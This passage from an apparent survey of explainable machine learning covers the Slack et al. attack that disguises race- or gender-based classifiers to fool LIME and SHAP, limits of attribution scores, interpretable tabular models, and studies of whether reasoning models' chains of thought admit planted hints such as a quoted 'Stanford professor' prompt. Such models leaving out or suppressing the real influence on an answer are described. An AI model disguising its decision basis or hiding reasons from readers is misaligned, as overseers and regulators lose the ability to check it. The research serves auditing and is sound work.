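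In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest vendor could exploit this difference. They built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone but used harmless features on inputs that looked artificial. One of their three datasets contained the 1,000 German loan applications behind the refusal letter described earlier. The table gives the share of test cases in which the disguise made a harmless feature rank as most important instead of the sensitive one.

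| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | race | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the disguise used two harmless features instead of one, it displaced race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of cases in COMPAS and 71% in Communities and Crime. Classifiers designed to fool SHAP also discriminated less consistently, giving the same verdict as the openly biased version in 75% to 91% of real cases, whereas those designed to fool LIME did so every time. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks.

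The result matters most to regulators who rely on LIME or SHAP to inspect a company's model, since the company has a motive to cheat. They should also look at the model's decisions about real people. The disguised classifiers still discriminated in those decisions, so comparing the outcomes for men and women would have exposed the bias without any explanation method.

### What attribution scores can't reveal

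Even without a dishonest vendor, SHAP scores can mislead people who want to know what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a model that uses only income might give an applicant a 50% chance of approval, which is also the average for all applicants. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the applicant's chance and the average. That difference is zero and income is the only feature, so income scores zero, whether a little more income would raise the applicant's chance sharply, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

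Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers every method that has two properties. The first is *completeness*, which means that the feature scores add up to the prediction's difference from the average prediction. The second is *linearity*, which means that when a model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along the way from a reference input to the actual one.

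Take any score and any way the model might behave near the applicant. The researchers showed that some model combines the two, because one can leave the model unchanged near the applicant and alter it elsewhere until the score comes out as required. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't work out the local behaviour. Formally, for any test based on such scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

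In a test of whether a feature matters, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a feature that does, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one that doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and the theorem shows that no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. It applies to flexible classes of model such as neural networks. For linear models, these methods give the right answer.

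A worst-case theorem does not show whether the problem arises in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method's feature scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's slope at the case being explained, did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

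The researchers recommend choosing a precise question and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a single feature matters, one can try n random values of it. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is the range over which the feature varies, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect 92% of real effects. The cost rises quickly when features change together: for ten features, the researchers estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. A refused applicant rarely needs so many. To learn whether an extra €2,000 of income would reverse the decision, the lender can enter the higher income and run the model once.

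Feature rankings can also be unstable. Burger fitted LIME surrogates to the same random forest in 250 cases and changed only how he sampled the artificial records. Shuffling the values of some or all features changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only drew a new sample. The surrogates' average error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Surrogates that imitate a model equally well can therefore rank different features first for the same decision.

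Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine what happens when the lender retrains the model. Their result concerns the *Rashomon set*, all models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's. If two features rise and fall together, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, some of these models will rely more on one and some on the other. A ranking of the features must therefore change from model to model to stay faithful to each, unless it declares a tie. The researchers checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

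They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This suits someone who wants to know which features generally matter for predicting defaults. But a refused applicant faced only one of those models. If it relied on income, income is the correct reason for the refusal, even if another retrained version would have relied on debt.

### Debugging and checking

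An engineer looking for faults needs less from an explanation than a refused applicant does, because the engineer only wants a lead to investigate and a false one just wastes some time. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time.

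A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. On a new collection of web pages, its accuracy was only 57%. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to remove, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages.

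Liu and Yang tested fault-finding on a larger scale. They planted one flaw in each of 24 of their stroke models, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor or lowering the predicted risk for a group of patients. GPT-6 Astra could query the models but not see inside them. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, nearly always listing it first. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

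It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test of the model's average behaviour. Most of these described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw.

This partly answers Rudin's concern that users can't tell which explanations are wrong. Each report made a specific claim about the model's outputs, so a program could test it with further queries before anyone relied on it. The language model's advantage over simpler tools is less clear. A script that the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well the language model would find a flaw nobody had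 anticipated.

Scientists sometimes hope that an accurate black box has discovered something new about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a faithful explanation of the model can't establish this on its own. For example, in Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered stroke models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. When the researchers kept only the relationships that also held in the original patients, the figure rose to 33%. An ordinary statistical search of the patient data, filtered in the same way, reached 30% without using the black boxes.

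## Whether an interpretable predictor can match a black box on tabular data

Rudin advises using a readable model from the start, and claims that such models predict as well as black boxes on tabular data. In tabular data, each row is a case and each column has a meaning on its own, such as a person's age or number of late payments. A single pixel of a photograph has no such meaning. Credit files, court records and much hospital data are tabular.

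### Trees, scoring systems and additive models

A *sparse decision tree* asks a few yes-or-no questions, and each sequence of answers leads to a prediction. A *rule list* is a tree with only one long branch. Rudin gives a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. She presents it as an alternative to COMPAS, which requires someone to enter 137 factors by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 75% of the questionnaires contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75).

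A *scoring system* adds up whole-number points. Doctors use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk that a critically ill patient will have a seizure, based mainly on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They add one point for each of five findings, such as a previous seizure, and two points for a sixth. The published risks follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

so one point means a 12% risk, three points 50%, and five points 88%. An algorithm, RiskSLIM, chose the findings and points. It minimises

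average logistic loss + C × number of findings used

while allowing only small whole numbers as points. Logistic loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and a larger C produces a shorter list.

An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Anyone can plot f₁ and see how the score changes with, say, age. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a straight line can't follow. But in a purely additive model, the effect of age can't depend on other features. Trees capture such dependence easily, though they need many splits to approximate a smooth curve. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a popular additive model, builds its curves from many small trees and can add terms for selected pairs of features.

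Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of interpretability by finding the model m with the lowest error c(m) under a complexity limit L(m) ≤ ℓ, then repeating this for different values of ℓ. Complexity might be the number of splits in a tree. If the lowest error barely falls as ℓ rises, a short model loses little accuracy. They also point out that size alone is an incomplete measure of interpretability. They compare two trees for classifying irises, each with three splits and two mistakes. In one, the first split separates the species fairly well, while in the other the first split is nearly useless until the reader has seen the rest.

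### Breiman's two cultures

In 2001, Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics. One assumes a form for the process that generated the data, often a linear one, and estimates its parameters. The other treats that process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman, who invented random forests, favoured the second culture, but he accepted that accuracy and interpretability conflict. He called this the *Occam dilemma*: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

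Breiman also introduced the term *Rashomon effect* for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman used the effect to argue against the first culture, since two statisticians could each find a well-fitting model and draw opposite conclusions about nature.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recounts an objection from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception.

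### When the true model predicts worse

Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives a mathematical reason for using separate models to test causes and make predictions. Suppose a researcher fits a model to a random sample and uses it to predict a new case. The expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in outcomes that no model could predict from the available features. Bias is the difference between the true average outcome and the model's prediction averaged over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. Variance is how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. A true causal model can have zero bias and still predict worse than a false one, because it has more quantities to estimate.

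Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points on average, and pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20. Half the patients take the drug. The causal model estimates a separate average for each group. The false model ignores the drug and uses one average for all patients, which is wrong by 1 point for each group.

| Patients in sample | Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
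|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | causal | 400 | 0 | 8 | 408 |
| 100 | false | 400 | 1 | 4 | 405 |
| 1,000 | causal | 400 | 0 | 0.8 | 400.8 |
| 1,000 | false | 400 | 1 | 0.4 | 401.4 |

With 100 patients, the model that denies the drug's effect predicts better. With 1,000, the causal model does.

This is a good reason to separate a model of the world from a prediction model, but not to separate a prediction from the explanation of how a model reached it, since the better predictor in the small sample was also easier to read. Rudin accepts that predictive and causal models can differ. Past crimes help predict future ones without causing them, so a readable model of reoffending need not be causal. To estimate a causal effect, she prefers to match nearly identical people who differ in one variable and compare their outcomes.

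### From many good models to simple ones

Rudin's case against the Occam dilemma starts from Breiman's own Rashomon effect. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model with the lowest loss. In this notation, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

where θ is the chosen margin. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of F that belongs to this set.

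Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. Their most intuitive version treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. Suppose 1% of 100,000 models are good and 526 of the 100,000 are simple. The chance that none of the simple ones is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. But simple models aren't a random sample, as the researchers acknowledge, so their main theorem relies on other assumptions:

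1. The simple class lies inside the complex class, as short trees lie inside the class of all trees.
2. The simple class *covers* the good models, which means that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ.
3. The loss is smooth. If two models are a distance δ apart, their losses differ by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
4. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain B models that are all more than 2δ apart.

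Each of the B models has a simple neighbour, and the models are too far apart for any two to share one, so there are at least B simple models, each with a loss at most Kδ above that of a good complex model. For example, if K = 1 and δ = 0.01, a complex model with a loss of 0.50 has a simple neighbour with a loss of at most 0.51. Standard learning theory then limits how much worse the simple models can do on new data.

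The result depends mostly on the second assumption, that simple models can closely imitate every good complex model. If they can, they can imitate the best one, and a large set only increases the number of simple alternatives. The researchers admit that most of their assumptions are hard to verify in practice. The third also excludes the plain error rate, because a tiny change in a score can switch a decision from approve to refuse. The theorem shows only that a simple model exists, and finding the best small tree or scoring system can be very hard computationally.

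They also looked for the pattern in 38 public datasets. For each split of the data, they sampled 250,000 trees with up to seven levels of questions and measured the share that came within five percentage points of the best error rate. Where that share was large, five standard algorithms tended to perform similarly. This suggests that a designer can quickly check whether a simple model is worth looking for by running several ordinary algorithms and seeing whether they all do about equally well. Five points is a wide margin for a lender, although the researchers report that other margins gave similar results.

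### Why noise helps simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why so many tabular datasets have large Rashomon sets. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome. Whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they happen to find a job, which no court record contains. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss.
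2. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data.
3. Analysts notice this gap when they test their models, and choose a simpler class. In four real datasets, the best tree depth fell as the researchers added noise.
4. A simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. The researchers proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets.

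Part of the effect follows from arithmetic. If chance flips each recorded outcome with probability ρ, a model with error rate e will have a measured error rate of e + ρ(1 − 2e). The gap between any two models therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.25, error rates of 10% and 14% become 30% and 32%, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. When the researchers flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees did rise on average.

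If the flips reflect real chance in people's lives, a lender will see the smaller gap between the models. If they come from clerks recording outcomes wrongly, the noise hides a real difference between the models. Noise also doesn't reduce a simple model's bias, so a more complex model can still predict better once there are enough records, as in the blood pressure example. The researchers describe the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets as supported mostly by experiments.

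In her 2025 essay, Rudin uses this to reply to Breiman, arguing that his two observations generally can't both hold for the same problem. If many different models are equally good, some are likely to be simple. She suggests that he saw a conflict because he compared black boxes with linear models and with trees from CART, an algorithm he co-developed in 1984. CART chooses one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Modern programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

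Rudin limits her claim to problems with enough noise and to simple classes of models that can represent the complex ones well. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not a noisy problem, because the photograph clearly either contains a chair or doesn't, and she accepts that complex neural networks dominate such tasks. She drew on her own work predicting manhole fires in New York from repair tickets and cable records, some dating from the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better there than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The power company's engineers could read the simpler model, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy.

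### The FICO contest

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released data on loan applicants for a contest in explaining black-box models. The task is to predict default from 23 features of each applicant's credit history. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note that the organisers assumed no model could be both accurate and interpretable. They compared seven methods on ten test sets.

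| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

The two-layer additive model groups related features, gives each group its own small risk score, and combines these scores into a final risk. It came first, 1.1 points ahead of the best black box, the support vector machine with a curved boundary.

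The additive model's lead over the black box could be due to chance. The ± figures are probably standard deviations across the ten test sets. If so, dividing them by √10 gives standard errors of 0.63 and 0.73 points for these two models, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 0.73²) ≈ 0.96 points. The lead is only slightly larger than that, and a rough 95% range for the true difference runs from 0.8 points in favour of the black box to 3.0 in favour of the additive model. Only the random forest is clearly behind, by about five standard errors, and even that gap becomes uncertain if the ± figures are already standard errors. These calculations are approximate because the ten training sets overlap and all the models were tested on the same cases.

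A single tree with seven endpoints reached about 72% accuracy, and an additive model with 11 features reached 72.4%. Each method's accuracy typically varied by about two points between test sets, so the tree's deficit of less than a point could easily be due to chance. The data therefore give no sign that interpretability reduces accuracy, and they make a loss of much more than one point unlikely. For a lender with a million customers, though, even a half-point loss would mean 5,000 more wrong decisions.

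The equally accurate models relied on different features. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but left the two-layer model's unchanged. The two-layer model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. A refused applicant would get different advice depending on which model the lender used. Algorithms can now list all the good small decision trees for a dataset, so a lender can look for one that also meets a fairness rule or never penalises a higher income.

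### Clean data and complicated patterns

If noise and good approximation explain these results, simple models should fall behind where either is missing. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) provides a test, comparing models on seven datasets by macro F1. This score balances missed cases against false alarms, weights every class equally, and has a maximum of 1. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

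| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the German loan applications, logistic regression scores within 0.015 of XGBoost, a gap that variation between test runs could explain. On forest cover, where models predict the type of forest from features of the terrain, XGBoost is nearly always right and the decision tree scores almost 0.1 lower. The dataset's 581,012 records also keep a complex model's variance low. Both results fit Rudin's account.

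The car ratings have no noise because their creators generated them from a written set of rules. A tree can express most of those rules but a weighted sum cannot, so a simple model also needs a form that suits the data. On the gesture data, the tree is 0.19 behind XGBoost, even though XGBoost itself makes many mistakes. A low score for the best model might suggest noisy data, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple model can match it. The study used ordinary decision trees and included no additive models, so a better interpretable model might close some of these gaps.

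Elhadri and colleagues' model, XNNTab, nearly matches XGBoost on the gesture data, with a score of 0.634. It takes the internal features of a neural network, splits them into a larger set of features that are rarely active together, and adds these up to make its prediction. A separate program then searches for a short rule to describe each feature. But the rules are descriptions added afterwards, and some fit badly. In the income data, the rule "not married, aged 22 or under, and working 32 hours a week or less" describes only 38% of the training records that strongly activate its feature. Predictions for forest cover use an average of 115 features each. XNNTab therefore keeps its accuracy by giving up much of the readability of a small tree.

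### What current benchmarks show

The hardest test of Rudin's claim comes from large benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a continually updated public leaderboard covering 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. Models receive Elo ratings, and a model rated d points above another should beat it on a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of datasets.

According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the standings from June 2026, the best EBM entry ranked 16th, about 160 points below LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. With that gap, the EBM entry should beat LightGBM on about 28% of datasets. The entry also combines several tuned EBMs, which makes it harder to interpret than a single EBM.

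The leading predictors on tabular data are now *tabular foundation models*. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a user's whole training table together with the new rows and predicts the new rows' outcomes, with no separate training for each dataset. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the model beat XGBoost with default settings on every small or medium-sized classification dataset. *TabPFN-3* (2026) handles up to a million training rows, and its strongest version leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, which implies a win on about 76% of datasets.

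The latest version is TabPFN-3.5 (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* ranked it third of 13 models on 19 datasets, with a rating of 1363. Another foundation model, LimiX-2, came first with 1503. Logistic regression scored 554, slightly above XGBoost's 527.

These results count against Rudin's statement that complex neural networks make no real progress on noisy problems, but Elo ratings record only which model won, so a model that is 0.1 points more accurate on every dataset would earn a huge rating. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) reports the actual margins in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. An older version of TabPFN averaged 0.872, a random forest 0.851 and a single ordinary decision tree 0.714. On numerai28.6,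 where the outcome is almost unpredictable, all seven models scored between 0.500 and 0.576. On a dataset about diseased trees, TabPFN reached 0.987 and the decision tree 0.714. The advantage of complex models therefore varies greatly with the data, as Rudin's theory predicts, so a designer has to measure it on their own data.

### Making foundation models readable

If a foundation model does predict better, the designer may want to make it readable without losing the advantage. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of a model called TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes:

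prediction = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the outcome of training case i, such as 1 for a default. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for cases that resemble the new one. If five past borrowers each have a weight of 0.2 and four of them defaulted, the predicted risk is 80%. On 55 datasets, versions of this design, called KernelICL, were 82.8% to 82.9% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the full TabICL.

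The most accurate versions spread their weights over many cases. Their effective number of cases was 12% to 29% of the training set, so with 1,000 past borrowers a reader would have to consider about 120 to 290 of them. Limiting the model to five cases reduced accuracy to 81.3%.

KernelICL measures resemblance between lists of numbers that the neural network computes for each case, so even with only five cases to look at, a refused applicant would learn which past borrowers the model treated as similar, but not what made them similar. In a diabetes dataset, the researchers found that the chosen neighbours were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, both known risk factors. That is reassuring, but it comes from studying an opaque step after the fact. The weights also understate the influence of the training data. The network uses the whole training table, including the outcomes,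 to compute its lists of numbers, so a past borrower with zero weight can still affect the prediction by changing who counts as similar.

Sena and Azevedo's ShapPFN explains features instead of cases. It computes a base value and one contribution per feature, and adds them up:

prediction score = base + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φₚ(x)

Each φ depends on the whole record x and not just on its own feature, unlike in an ordinary additive model. The contribution of age can differ between two people of the same age, so it can't be plotted as a single curve. ShapPFN averaged an AUC of 0.848, the same as a matching model without the contributions but below TabPFN's 0.872.

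Contributions that add up to the prediction aren't necessarily meaningful. Without the part of the training that pushes them towards SHAP values, the contributions still added up to the prediction but explained only 18% of the variation in SHAP scores, compared with 96% for the full version. The full version produces its scores in 0.06 seconds on average instead of 610 seconds. It also has SHAP's limits, including Bilodeau and colleagues' result that such scores can't be used to tell how the prediction would change if a feature changed.

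### Should tested accuracy come first?

Some people would choose the more accurate model even if nobody could read it. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, because they had evidence that it helped. London argues that where causal knowledge is this poor, carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works. A readable model may even mislead doctors into treating its associations as causes.

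The objection is strongest against people who expect a prediction model to explain disease. A scoring system doesn't explain disease either, but it shows which findings produced the score, so a doctor can notice a wrongly entered value or allow for something about the patient that the model doesn't include.

Test accuracy can also hide a dangerous error. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had given those patients intensive care. A model that used the pattern to recommend sending them home would have looked accurate on past records. The researchers could see the error in a readable model and remove it. A trial in actual use might also have exposed it, but only after putting patients at risk.

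London's standard applies equally to readable models and black boxes. According to Rudin, researchers validated 2HELPS2B, a readable model, on 2,111 patients from several hospitals, and using it reduced EEG monitoring by 63.6% per patient. A hospital has to choose between accuracy and readability only when a black box has outperformed the best readable model anyone could find in such tests.

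## Language models that write their own reasons, and the split into solver and translator

Scoring systems and short trees need data in columns with fixed meanings, so they can't answer a chemistry question in ordinary English. Language models can, and they also write out reasons. A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes before giving an answer. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers trained to write long chains of thought, mostly by rewarding correct results.

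### Two routes to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it. Write x for the question, c for the chain of thought and y for the answer. The process looks like the scorecard in the loan example:

x → c → y

The model writes its reasoning, c, and then reads it back when it writes the answer, but it can still read the question too, so the answer can also depend directly on the question (x → y). A chain of thought is therefore both the working and the explanation, as in a single-model design, only to the extent that the answer depends on it. For example, a model that assesses loans might become likely to refuse as soon as it reads the postcode, write a paragraph about the length of the loan, and refuse regardless of what the paragraph contains. The paragraph would then play no more part in the decision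 than the letter played in the random forest's decision.

Researchers can test this by changing the readable part, as the clerk did with the scorecard. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the whole chain of thought with three dots and ask for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the text. Lanham and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They also cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. So the same model may rely on its written reasoning for one question but not for another.

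A model's architecture also affects how much of its reasoning happens in text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. According to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running the same layers of a network several times before writing the next token. The extra passes produce no text, so more of the computation can bypass c.

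### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the real reason for a model's answer, which makes it hard to check the stated one. The hint test gets around this by planting a reason:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
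4. Check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.

The score is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not score consistently higher.

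How often chains of thought acknowledged the hint depended on its type. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into a database. Young also describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

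The score depends partly on the checking method. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table shows both results for five of the tested models. The last two columns come from a cruder keyword search, which Young ran separately on the chain of thought and on the final answer that users normally see.

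| Model | Sonnet judge | Phrases, then panel | Keywords in chain of thought | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 28.6% |

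For the professor hint, the phrase method found that 97.3% of the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but the Sonnet judge classified only 53.9% as relying on the professor's view in their stated reasoning. A reader who saw the professor mentioned might still suspect the hint's influence, so the right method depends on whether the text has to state the cause or only give a reader enough information to suspect it.

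DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% doesn't show that models have improved, because Young used more explicit hints and more lenient judging than Chen and colleagues, and the provider may have updated the model in between. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. Moving the target option to first place, with no added text, produced 186 switches, compared with 650 for the claim about an earlier conversation. If the hint didn't cause some of those 650 switches, the chain of thought had no influence to report in those cases, and 35.5% is too low.

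Young interprets the gap between the last two columns as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing mention of it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would not learn about the hints.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs huge numbers of operations simultaneously, and any short text about them must leave most of them out. A chain of thought could correctly describe the steps that led to the answer but omit the hint that prompted them.

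They ran the hint test on three small language models, and it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. When they replaced these chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and as many as 60% changed for one model and hint type. In those cases the model had needed the text, even though the text didn't mention the hint. They also trained the models to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that, once forgotten, led to a different answer.

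They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let x be the original question and c the reasoning the model wrote for it. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and c′ the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

both averaged over many questions. For example, suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 20% chance at first. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 35%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the hint but inserting the new reasoning gives 50%, an indirect effect of 30 points. The new reasoning would then carry more of the hint's influence than the hint itself, even if it never mentions a professor.

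In the three small models, the professor hint always had an indirect effect. When the hint was an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests that the model took the answer from the key and wrote reasons to match. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in earlier examples, the indirect effect was usually larger.

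These results show that a chain of thought can be a real step in the computation without being a full explanation. In concept bottleneck terms, the step from c to y may be readable while the step from x to c is unexplained. A user who reads an argument for option C can see how the answer follows from it, but can't tell that the model would have argued for option B if nobody had mentioned a professor. A user checking whether an improper influence affected the decision needs that missing information most.

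Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 samples. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from brevity. But if each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%. Users normally get one chain of thought, which at that rate would usually leave the hint out. For the answer key and the black squares, extra samples made little difference in the small models.

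The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that did. The researchers repeated the tests that change the reasoning, using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### When training penalises the reasoning

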